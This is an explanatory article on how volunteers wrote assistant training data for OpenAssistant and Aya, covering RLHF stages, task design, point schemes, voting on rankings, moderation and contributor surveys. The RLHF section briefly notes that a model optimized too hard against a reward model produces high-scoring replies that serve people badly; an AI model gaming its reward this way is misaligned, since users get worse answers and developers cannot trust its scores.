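# Volunteer-written training data for AI assistants: what motivated contributors, and why OpenAssistant ended

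## What assistant data is, and how volunteers came to write it

Assistant data consists of the examples and judgements that developers use to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to answer requests helpfully. Without this data, a model would continue a user's text instead of replying to it. Companies that build commercial assistants usually pay people to write and judge the examples, but in 2023 two large projects set out to use volunteers instead. OpenAssistant, which developed around the German nonprofit LAION, drew over 13,500 contributors and closed within a year of starting. Aya, a multilingual project organised by the research lab Cohere For AI, published its data in 2024.

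### Why predicting text is not enough

Developers first train a language model on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but nothing in its training makes it treat a question as something to answer.

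Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in January 2022, used the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" as a stock example of how GPT-3, the company's base model, could fail to follow instructions. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Leike expected GPT-3 to produce more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, rather than explain the landing. On the web, such sentences often appear in lists of similar ones, so another list item is a good prediction. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives a slightly different version, in which GPT-3 turns to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang instead.

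### One prompt through three stages

The remedy that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. The method has three stages, and the moon-landing prompt can go through all of them.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** A person reads the prompt and writes the reply that a good assistant ought to give, perhaps three short sentences about people who flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. That reply is a demonstration: an example, written out in full, of how the assistant should answer a prompt. Developers then train the model further to imitate it. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y^\star$, training minimises

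$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens already written. This is the same next-token prediction as before, on different text. OpenAI's set for this stage held about 13,000 training prompts.

**Reward modelling.** Demonstrations are slow to write, and a single one doesn't show which of two decent replies is better. So the fine-tuned model generates several replies to the moon-landing prompt, and a person ranks them. In Lambert's example, one reply states that the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing in 1969, with astronauts collecting samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, but the second is better suited to the six-year-old in the prompt.

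Records of such choices are preference data: they show which of two or more replies to the same prompt people, or in some later work a model, judged better. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine replies at a time, which is economical, since one ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. It treats the chance that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ as

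$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rocket story scored 2.0 and the Apollo summary 0.5 (invented numbers), the predicted chance that a person prefers the rocket story would be about 82%. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this training.

**Reinforcement learning.** No person has to write or rank anything in the last stage. The model generates a fresh reply to the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In its basic form the quantity to maximise is

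$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its state after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model optimized too hard for its score produces high-scoring replies that serve people badly. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

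Axios reported that, after this process, InstructGPT's reply to Leike's prompt began with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully built prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. This improvement took only a few tens of thousands of prompts, on top of a base model trained on vastly more text. The small number of prompts made a volunteer effort conceivable, since nobody could crowdsource the pretraining corpus.

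Researchers have disagreed about how much the small amount of data used in fine-tuning contributes. In 2023, some argued that a base model already contains nearly everything and that fine-tuning only teaches it a format. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks this badly underestimates the later stages of training, though he accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour substantially.

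### What the public did not have

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It said it had used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, and that human trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It did not publish the conversations.

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber and one of OpenAssistant's founders, said a year later in *OpenAssistant* (2023), an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, that outsiders had lacked the base models and "mainly the data sets". The shortage of base models eased without volunteers' help. By the following April, outsiders could build on Meta's LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use, and on Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, whose licence allowed it. Human-written assistant data was harder to get.

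Many academic datasets existed, and OpenAI had already tested whether they were good enough to train an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two big public compilations of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The likely reason is that academic collections lean towards tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

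The other option was synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. Stanford's Alpaca, with 52,000 examples, was the best-known open case. Another, Vicuna, combined prompts from people with replies from a language model. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the paper that presents the volunteers' dataset, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) judged the synthetic sets limited in complexity, creativity and quality because they depended on a fixed list of instruction types. The researchers were not neutral, having just spent months collecting human-written data, and only training comparisons can settle the question. Most open groups could not afford to buy human data, which Lambert estimates requires a budget of \$100,000 to \$1 million.

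### OpenAssistant

The project began as LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, a page that invited members of two Discord chat communities, LAION's and Kilcher's, to pick up any unassigned task. The code repository dates from 13 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder names four founders: Andreas Köpf, Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. LAION, a registered association, was already known in the field for the image datasets used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Hahn's article *OpenAssistant*, which describes Köpf and Kilcher as the driving force. But in the interview, Kilcher called himself "mostly the noisemaker" and said others had done considerably more of the work.

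Volunteers also built the software and trained the models. According to LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*, LAION organised the project and a worldwide team of volunteers developed it. Companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI provided computing power.

The project's stated aim was an assistant that anyone could use and adapt, and LAION wanted it small enough to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. According to the project's README, a copy of which is kept by ecosyste.ms, the team planned to reach a first version "as fast as possible" by following the three steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT, starting with more than 50,000 human-written pairs of prompt and reply. It planned to encourage volunteers with a leaderboard and gifts for top contributors. Volunteers were also supposed to rank replies generated by a model, as OpenAI's labelers did, but in practice they ranked replies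 written by other volunteers.

OpenAssistant released its models, code and data on 15 April 2023. That day Stanley (2023), a member of the team, reported four months of work and over 50,000 instruction–response pairs, which met the README's goal. Several other totals circulated. In the official announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher cited more than 600,000 human-generated data points, roughly the combined number of messages and ratings.

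The paper by Kilcher and colleagues has the exact count: 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from over 13,500 volunteers. The messages hang together in conversation trees, each of which starts from one opening prompt and branches into alternative replies by different people. A few things about the headline number are worth knowing before comparing it with anything else:

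- Models generated 8,576 of the messages, so people submitted 152,867.
- Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consisted of an opening prompt that nobody had yet answered. These lone prompts are nearly a third of all messages.
- Only 10,968 trees were complete, and they held 92,365 messages.
- Messages in the assistant's role, the ones that can serve as demonstrations, numbered 69,614.

Even the reduced figures compare well in quantity with the roughly 13,000 prompts in OpenAI's demonstration set. The many unanswered prompts also reflect the fact that OpenAssistant's contributors had to write questions as well as answers. OpenAI's labelers wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, but after that most prompts came from customers trying out the company's earlier models. OpenAssistant had no such users at the start.

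Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October 2023, a little over ten months after the repository opened. Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, summarized Kilcher as declaring victory while admitting that the running costs of infrastructure and moderation had become too high to justify. Willison dates the project's start to January, after the repository opened. The team published a final dataset, OASST2, and shut down the public chat service.

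### Aya

Aya began because almost all the data for teaching models to follow instructions was in English, and translating it tends to introduce errors and miss cultural context. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project to collect original material from fluent speakers instead. Over eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on the project's website. The dataset has 204,114 pairs of prompts and completions (replies) in 65 languages, with about 2% in English. The same team also released the far larger Aya Collection, but it made those 513 million examples by filling templates with data from existing datasets and by machine translation, so they don't show what volunteers can write.

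Contributors to Aya could write a new prompt-and-reply pair, edit an existing one or rate its quality. They did not rank different replies to the same prompt, so Aya supplied demonstrations for the first training stage but no preference data. OpenAssistant collected both. OpenAssistant had more than four times as many contributors, but Aya covered nearly twice as many languages and ended with more pairs than OpenAssistant had messages.

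### Without wages

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In 2023, the software company Databricks had its own employees write the examples for its Dolly model. Both companies could decide who wrote, what they wrote about and how long they stayed, because they were paying the writers.

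OpenAssistant and Aya could give volunteers guidelines but couldn't require them to keep contributing. Why did people continue, and how much did the points and leaderboards in both projects motivate them? Why did OpenAssistant end when thousands of people had been willing to help? Were the replies good enough for a model developer to choose them over data from paid writers or another model?

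## How the platforms divided, rewarded and checked the work

OpenAssistant's website gave each volunteer one small task at a time, such as answering a question or judging somebody else's answer. It joined the results into conversation trees, so nobody had to write a whole conversation. Volunteers earned points for finishing a task, and more later if other volunteers liked what they had written. Aya's platform also gave points, but its tasks were larger and its rules simpler.

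### One tree, from prompt to completion

Below a tree's opening prompt, the assistant's replies alternate with follow-ups from the person asking, whom the project called the prompter. Volunteers wrote both. Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message reads as an ordinary conversation.

OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of design slides from early January 2023, uses the prompt "Teach me Chess" as an example. At that stage the designers planned three main tasks (replying, labelling and ranking) and wanted people to be able to do them on a website or through a Discord bot. The same prompt can also explain the finished system, which Kilcher and colleagues describe in detail.

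Writing an opening prompt was a popular task, and prompts came in faster than volunteers could answer them, so the site used a lottery to choose a limited number to continue. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, no more than 100 trees could be active at once, and the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language when 1,000 were already waiting. The second limit can't have applied throughout, because the released dataset contains 52,159 unanswered prompts, all still in the lottery, and 1,000 for each of its 35 languages would come to only 35,000. The team did change its settings during collection.

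After the lottery picked the chess prompt, three volunteers reviewed it. They marked whether it was spam and whether it broke a guideline, for example by containing hate speech or someone's personal information. They could also rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. The prompt needed an acceptance score of 0.6 to advance. If that score was the share of reviewers who approved, two out of three were enough. A rejected prompt ended its tree. Kilcher and colleagues thought this check needed the most care, because dozens of later tasks could depend on a single prompt.

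Volunteers then extended the tree by writing replies to "Teach me Chess". Three people reviewed each reply, and someone in the prompter's role continued the conversation, perhaps with "What's the best move?", the example in the slides. People could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, with a preference for whatever the trees needed most.

Replying as the assistant took the most work. The guidelines called for information that credible sources could back up, warnings when a question touched on medicine, law or chemistry, and at least two common viewpoints when somebody wanted an opinion. Even so, many volunteers told the organisers they enjoyed this task most because the topics varied so much. Prompters had an easier task because they could ask for clarification, change their minds or change the subject, and the project valued variety more than polish.

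If more than 25 people skipped replying to a message, the software halted the whole conversation tree. It also deleted any reply that received more than four red flags.

In the last step, volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message by dragging them into order. They could also mark all of them as factually wrong. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer belonged below a correct one and above an incorrect one. Once the tree had all its messages, reviews and rankings, it was complete and ready for release.

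### Why the tasks were so small

Kilcher and colleagues split the work into single steps because volunteers leave partway through. If one person had to write a four-message chess conversation alone and quit after the second message, the project would have half a conversation and nobody assigned to finish it. In a tree, other people can review that second message as soon as it arrives, rank it against a rival reply and continue from it. Small tasks also suit people who have only five minutes to spare. The drawback is that the person who writes the follow-up often didn't ask the original question and has to guess what a stranger would want to know next.

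Aya used a larger unit of work, a prompt with its completion, which Singh and colleagues then had other people check and correct, following a crowdsourcing pattern called find-fix-verify. A volunteer who submitted one pair and never came back had still supplied a complete training example. If an OpenAssistant volunteer left after writing one prompt, somebody else had to answer it, and usually nobody did. OpenAssistant's design saved the work of people who left partway through a conversation, but it also let prompts, the easiest part to write, pile up unanswered.

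The published settings indicate how much labour a finished tree required. The target was nine messages. Each message could have at most two replies, and each assistant reply received one follow-up. Within these limits, an opening prompt, two assistant replies, one follow-up to each of them, and two assistant replies to each follow-up would reach the target exactly ($1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9$). Such a tree contains three pairs of competing assistant replies.

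| Task | Calculation | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | 1 prompt, 6 assistant replies, 2 follow-ups | 9 |
| Reviewing messages | 9 messages × 3 reviews | 27 |
| Ranking assistant replies | 3 pairs × 3 rankings | 9 |
| Total | | 45 |

Each message takes five tasks, four of which are judging what somebody wrote. The tree takes 36 tasks before any ranking starts.

The project's totals are a little lower. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks and the dataset has 161,443 messages, or about 3.9 tasks per message. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Most trees never grew beyond a prompt, so they had no replies to rank, which lowers the ratio, and the settings varied. Some tasks presumably went into messages that moderators later deleted, which raises it. Still, the published settings seem to be a fair guide to the finished trees, which averaged 8.4 messages each. The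 461,292 quality ratings come to 2.9 per message, also close to the target of three if each rating represents one review.

OpenAssistant needed volunteers to do far more judging than writing, and to write more answers than questions. Left to themselves, volunteers liked writing questions, so the organisers used points partly to steer them towards the other tasks.

### What earned points

The rewards OpenAssistant planned in its README included a leaderboard and gifts. The working system had the leaderboard, along with points and levels, but Kilcher and colleagues mention no gifts in their description of it. They treat the points as a main part of quality control, alongside human moderators. The points were meant to make people write better as well as more.

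An assistant reply earned more points than an opening prompt because it took more effort. The site held back a significant part of the points until other people had seen the message. A volunteer could gain many more points if reviewers decided that the message wasn't spam and rankers placed it high, but could lose points if they labelled it spam or voted it down. Accumulated points raised a volunteer's level, which showed veteran status but carried no privileges. The team considered giving high-level users first pick of the more engaging tasks. The site also had daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

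LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, a page of documentation for the site's software, lists the counts that the system kept for each person beside the score:

- prompts, assistant replies and follow-ups that the person had submitted, and how many of each the project had accepted
- assistant replies that came first, second or third in a ranking
- simple and full labelling tasks
- rankings in total, and "good" rankings, which were presumably those that agreed with the consensus
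- the length of the person's current streak of active days

A good chess lesson could therefore be counted three times, when its author submitted it, when reviewers accepted it and when it ranked first. A prompt counted for much less. At one point the developers cut its weight in the score to 0.1, because the trees had plenty of prompts but too few replies and reviews.

Deferring some of the points discourages contributors from sending in lots of short, careless replies, which would be the fastest way up the leaderboard if every reply earned its full reward on submission. But the deferred points depend on reviewers' judgement, and the scheme did little to reward careful reviewing. Contributors complained that labelling a reply seemed to earn the same amount however thoroughly they checked it. To use invented numbers, a reviewer who glances at each reply for 20 seconds gets through 15 in the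 five minutes that a conscientious reviewer spends looking up a single claim, and so earns 15 times as many points. The guidelines told reviewers to research whether a reply was accurate and to skip it if they couldn't tell, so anyone who followed them fell behind on the leaderboard.

If reviewers mostly check whether an answer sounds right, writers earn the deferred points for answers that sound right. Messages near the top of a tree also had more chances to collect votes than a reply at the end, however good it was, because everyone who worked further down the tree saw the earlier messages.

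The form for assistant replies also had a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages. The bar probably discouraged one-line answers, but it was somewhat at odds with the guidelines, which asked writers to keep replies concise.

Aya's scheme was simpler. Singh and colleagues gave two points for an original pair of prompt and completion. Working on an existing pair could earn up to three: one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the completion. Volunteers earned these points without waiting for others to judge their work. A volunteer who rated an existing pair and changed a few words in both the prompt and the completion could apparently earn more than one who wrote an original question about local history and answered it properly.

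These rates favour revising over writing. That may be reasonable for a project that starts with many mediocre examples, and revision also suits people on phones, who made up 46% of Aya's users. But the project also wanted new material that reflected each speaker's own culture, and for that purpose it seems the rates should have favoured writing. The organisers later introduced a different measure, the Aya Score.

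Aya's leaderboard showed daily, weekly and cumulative scores, and people could filter it by language, so a Wolof speaker could compare scores with other Wolof speakers. Singh and colleagues hoped this would create a sense of community among speakers of each language.

OpenAssistant's points rules encouraged people to write assistant replies that other volunteers would approve of, while Aya's encouraged them to contribute steadily, and especially to make edits. Neither scheme gave extra points for checking facts.

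### When rankers disagreed

Three people who rank the same replies will often put them in different orders, and a reward model needs one consensus to learn from. Kilcher and colleagues treated this as an election. They used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman devised, which works as follows:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many rankers prefer one to the other.
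2. Sort these results from the most lopsided to the closest.
3. Accept them in that order, but skip any result that would contradict the ones already accepted.
4. Read off the final order.

Suppose three people rank three replies to "Teach me Chess". Reply A explains how the pieces move, reply B recommends a beginner's book, and reply C is a joke. Two people choose the order A, B, C and the third chooses B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, so the method accepts those results first. Two of the three prefer A to B, so it accepts that result next. None of these results conflict, so the consensus is A, B, C.

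The method is more useful when the majorities form a cycle. With nine rankers, for example, four might choose A, B, C, while three choose C, A, B and two choose B, C, A. A would then beat B by 7 to 2, B would beat C by 6 to 3, and C would beat A by 5 to 4. No single order can satisfy all three majorities. Ranked pairs keeps the first two and drops the third, the narrowest, so the result is again A, B, C.

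With three rankers and three replies, a circle can arise only if every contest ends 2 to 1. All the results are then equally strong, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide. Under the published settings, a message could have at most two replies, and with two the procedure amounts to a majority vote. The more elaborate part of the method therefore mattered only for messages with three or more replies. Such messages must have existed at some stage, because the leaderboard record has a count for replies in third place.

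How much do three rankers help? Suppose that one reply really is better and that each ranker, independently, recognises it 70% of the time. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

That is an improvement of about eight percentage points for three times the work. It also depends on the rankers making different mistakes. If all three tend to fall for a confident answer with a wrong fact, adding more rankers like them doesn't help.

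The merged order also leaves out how close the vote was. A reply that won 3 to 0 and one that won 2 to 1 both end up first. A reward model trained only on the order will treat a narrow preference the same as a unanimous one.

### Moderators and the Trollboard

Ordinary volunteers did most of the checking. Moderators looked at messages that reviewers had labelled as breaking the guidelines, and at messages that users had reported through the site or on Discord. They could delete one message or everything a person had written. The project kept deleted messages but left them out of the training data.

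Moderators were also volunteers, and there were far fewer of them than contributors. To help them decide where to look, the site had a second leaderboard that only they used, the "Trollboard". It ranked people by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. A moderator could start at the top and review the work of the most likely troublemakers, instead of handling one complaint at a time. This needed no extra work from anyone, because reviewers were already producing the labels. But complaints also add up as a person writes more, so a prolific contributor could attract attention through volume alone unless moderators allowed for it.

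Kilcher and colleagues judged the Trollboard effective, though they measured moderation as a whole. They ran Detoxify, an automatic toxic-language detector, on 74,781 messages in five languages. Volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422 of these. The average score for obscenity was 1.965% among the removed messages and 0.574% among the rest. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.39% and 0.177%.

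So moderation did remove more of the offensive material. But the scores were low even among the deleted messages, so most deletions must have had some other reason. Kilcher and colleagues mention factual errors and bad grammar. Deleting a message also meant deleting every reply below it. In the nine-message chess tree, deleting one of the two first replies would also remove its follow-up and two further replies, four messages in all. A toxicity detector can't assess whether moderators were right about the facts, which is arguably the more important question for assistant data.

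### Replies pasted from ChatGPT

The volunteers were writing by hand what ChatGPT could produce for free in seconds. The guidelines prohibited copying text from other sources without editing it, and named ChatGPT in bold.

Some volunteers copied their answers despite the rule against it. When the Reddit user coconautico was recruiting for the project, a sceptical commenter said that writing an assistant reply was much harder than any of the other tasks, and that they would much rather paste in a Wikipedia summary or ChatGPT's output. The commenter asked how the project knew that people weren't doing this. In reply, coconautico agreed that many were, some out of laziness and some because they didn't know the rule, but argued that it didn't matter. Each question had several answers and plenty of people ranking them, so the good answers would rise to the top.

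"Many" was an impression with no count behind it. A bigger problem with the argument about ranking is that it only works if the copied answers are worse. Ranking can remove a lazy paste that misses the question, but not a fluent, well-organised ChatGPT answer, because people will often prefer that to what a tired volunteer wrote. The deferred points then go to the person who pasted it. The project also cared about where the text came from, because part of its purpose was to have data that didn't depend on another company's model. Commenters in the same Reddit thread raised a legal worry too. They quoted terms from OpenAI that forbade using its services to develop competing models, and one of them called training on such output "a hard no" for the project.

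Kilcher and colleagues report that, besides relying on ranking, the organisers banned users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted those users' contributions. They also ran automatic tests, such as searching for the phrase "as a large language model" or a mention of ChatGPT's September 2021 knowledge cutoff, and encouraged volunteers to vote down generic replies. They accepted that these measures couldn't catch everything and that the data might need more filtering after release.

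The filter could miss text pasted from a chatbot because the stock phrases it looked for tend to appear when a chatbot declines a request or warns about its limits. A pasted explanation of how the knight moves in chess would contain none of them, and anyone who pasted a longer answer could delete the sentence that gave it away. The filter could also catch volunteers who had written their own answers. OpenAssistant's guidelines required volunteers who answered a medical question to warn that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong, and a volunteer who followed this rule might well write something close to a phrase the filter looked for.

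Anyone who wants only human writing can leave out the 8,576 messages the project marked as synthetic, but Kilcher and colleagues don't estimate how many undeclared synthetic messages got past the checks. The dataset is therefore mostly human-written as far as anyone could tell at the time, which is a weaker description than "human-generated".

Paying the writers would not in itself have stopped them from pasting in ChatGPT's answers. Someone paid a fixed sum for each reply gains from pasting just as someone earning points does, and also has money at stake. The leaderboard gave volunteers a reason to paste that they would not have had if they had wanted only to help build an open alternative to ChatGPT.

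## What contributors said and what they did: surveys and activity records

OpenAssistant's organisers posted a questionnaire on the project's Discord channel, asking volunteers who they were, why they contributed and what they thought of the work. Kilcher and colleagues report 270 responses, and nearly all respondents said they were glad to have taken part. But activity records show that a small group wrote a large part of OpenAssistant's data, and that the average volunteer in the Aya project was active for five days.

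### What 270 volunteers answered

Respondents rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website made clear what to do | 80.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| I could always ask the community and moderators for help | 58.5% | 31.9% | 9.6% |
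| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62.2% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41.5% | 37.0% | 21.5% |
| The messages I rated or ranked were of high quality | 59.3% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| Overall, I'm glad I contributed | 95.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Among survey respondents, 81% strongly agreed that they were glad to have contributed, but only 20% strongly agreed that the tasks were enjoyable. Overall, 258 were glad and 168 found the tasks enjoyable, so at least 90 respondents, a third of the total, were glad for some reason other than enjoying the tasks.

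Many respondents had little or no earlier experience with community projects. OpenAssistant was the first for 111 of them. Another 110 had contributed to a few, and only 44 described themselves as contributors to multiple open-source projects.

### Who did not answer

The 270 respondents made up about 2% of OpenAssistant's volunteers. To respond, a volunteer had to be on Discord, see the announcement and care enough to fill in a form in English. Someone who answered a few prompts and then forgot about the site probably wouldn't have done so. In an early draft of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that the method favoured people who were active around the time of the announcement. They planned to email all registered users and translate the questionnaire into Spanish and other languages, but the later version, with 270 answers, still mentions only the Discord announcement.

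Aya at first let people sign in only with a Discord account, which limited who could contribute. When Singh and colleagues learned that people in some countries couldn't reach Discord or rarely used it, they added Google accounts as an alternative.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose OpenAssistant had 1,000 regulars, 98% of them glad to have contributed, and 12,500 people who had drifted away, 60% of them glad. If 250 regulars and 20 of the others fill in the form, about 257 of the 270 answers will be positive, or 95%. The true share among all 13,500 volunteers would be 63%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a result of 96% is possible even if many people who never saw the form were indifferent.

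Similar surveys have also reached the people with the strongest ties to the work. *Building Better* (2024) collected 81 responses from researchers who work on under-resourced languages. Over 90% of respondents chose not to stay anonymous, and 80% asked for updates on the project.

Wikipedia's researchers tried harder to reach people outside the core. In *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) studied Wikipedia's volunteer administrators, who can delete pages and block users. They surveyed more than 800 current administrators, who were highly motivated, and over 2,000 editors who met the formal requirements but did not hold the role. These editors knew little about the job, found the requirements unclear and had little initial interest in it, which a survey of current administrators alone would not have shown. The researchers also interviewed seven former administrators,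 but got no reply from any who had stopped taking part in Wikipedia altogether.

The bias almost certainly inflates the shares who were glad and who enjoyed the tasks. Its effect on the share who found the tasks repetitive is harder to judge, because bored people leave and go uncounted, while people who stay have done enough tasks to notice how alike they are.

### Six motives

The questionnaire also asked volunteers why they contributed. Kilcher and colleagues charted the answers by level of education, but in their discussion they report only that the motives were very diverse, without ranking them. That diversity counts against any single explanation of why people joined. Evidence for the relative weight of different motives has to come from answers to other survey questions, how the projects recruited, and studies of similar volunteers. The likely motives are enjoyment, belief in open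 AI, wanting the product, belonging to a community, learning and recognition.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, places motives on a scale according to how far people act from their own choice. At one end is intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task because it is interesting. At the other end, people act only to get a reward or avoid a penalty. In between, people willingly do a task that doesn't interest them because they value its purpose. According to the theory, motivation lasts better when people feel capable, free to choose and connected to others.

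**Enjoyment** is the only clearly intrinsic motive of the six. Most respondents found the tasks engaging, and many volunteers said they liked writing as the assistant. But under the project's published settings, four-fifths of the tasks in a finished conversation tree were reviewing or ranking other people's messages, and there is no comparable report of volunteers enjoying those. If enjoyment had been the main motive, volunteers would have written many messages but reviewed and ranked few.

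**Belief in open AI** lies in the middle of the scale. The organisers appealed to it on 5 February 2023 in *We Need Your Help!*, where Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues (2023) asked people to help collect data for "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT", without mentioning fun or prizes. People who run other open projects give similar reasons. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, whose motives included widening access to AI, promoting open science and getting more languages represented. These were people who built models, though, and someone who founds or leads a project has usually thought more about its ideals than someone who spends ten minutes ranking replies.

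Most open-source programmers surveyed say they contribute for fun, out of altruism or from a sense of kinship with other developers. Ideology and a need for the software can bring people in, but those who stay tend to stay because they like the work. If the same is true of people who write assistant data, belief in open AI would have helped attract volunteers but done much less to keep them, particularly those who got the reviewing tasks.

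**Wanting the product** is a weaker motive for contributing than it looks. Survey respondents wanted OpenAssistant for many different personal uses, but anyone would be able to use the finished assistant, whether or not they had helped. With 13,500 contributors, one person's 20 replies would make no noticeable difference, so a person who wanted only the product could wait for it.

This reasoning changes for a small language. A Sindhi speaker who joined Aya could see that few others were contributing, and if that person stopped, there might be no Sindhi data. Singh and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to contribute may have depended partly on whether they thought current technology served their language badly. This is one possible reason they give for the differences between regions, along with the value of people's time and cultural attitudes to sharing data. Similarly, respondents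 to *Building Better* said that, besides scientific curiosity, their main motive was the lack of resources for the languages they cared about.

**Belonging** seems to have mattered to some people and not to others. In OpenAssistant's survey, 59% of respondents felt they could always ask the community or the moderators for help. Nearly a third had no opinion, perhaps because they had never asked, even though the respondents were on the project's own Discord channel. A large community can also put people off. *BigScience* (2022) describes an open research workshop that built a multilingual language model called BLOOM. Most participants joined voluntarily and without pay for the work. In a survey at the end, they complained about poor communication between groups and about how hard it was for latecomers to get oriented among so many channels.

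Learning and recognition probably motivate programmers more than they motivate people who write data. Linåker and colleagues list developing skills and publishing research among people's reasons for joining BigScience. A programmer who fixes OpenAssistant's website learns something useful for a job and has a public record of the fix. Somebody who ranks 300 pairs of replies learns less that an employer would want, and the released messages carry user identifiers, which do little for a person's reputation. OpenAssistant did publish a list of contributors who wanted to be named. Its leaderboards also offered recognition, but the questionnaire's published results don't show how much contributors cared about them.

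Even a properly ranked list of motives would need to be checked against behaviour, because people don't always know why they do things and tend to prefer the more flattering reasons. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development*, Amit and Feitelson asked 521 developers 66 questions about 11 possible motivators, including enjoyment, learning and ownership of the code. They also checked the validity of the answers, partly by comparing them with the developers' activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAssistant had data for a similar check, because its software counted each volunteer's tasks, but Kilcher and colleagues report no attempt to compare the questionnaire answers with those counts.

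### A few people did much of the work

OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. That averages about 46 tasks each, roughly the work that went into one finished conversation tree under the published settings. But Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of "power users" had contributed a significant proportion of the dataset.

Very different distributions could produce the same average. For example, if nine out of ten volunteers had completed 10 tasks each, the remaining 1,350 would have completed about 373 each, together doing 81% of the work. This split is hypothetical but consistent with the published totals.

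The dataset that OpenAssistant released has a user identifier and a timestamp for each message, so it should be possible to get more exact figures, such as how many people wrote half of it or how many came back after their first week. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. Kilcher and colleagues suspected some users of entering data by automated means, so the accounts with the most messages may belong to the most devoted volunteers or to people running scripts, and a count alone can't distinguish them.

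Skewed participation is normal on sites where people write for free. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019) analysed an archive, downloaded in August 2016, of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. It found that 47.7% of the people who had posted answers had posted exactly one, and 48.7% of those who had asked questions had asked exactly one. The number of users with $k$ answers fell roughly in proportion to $k^{-3}$, which would make people with 200 answers about an eighth as common as people with 100. A similar pattern appears where people write for their own purposes. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined WildChat, a later collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a few extremely prolific users, many of them generating fiction.

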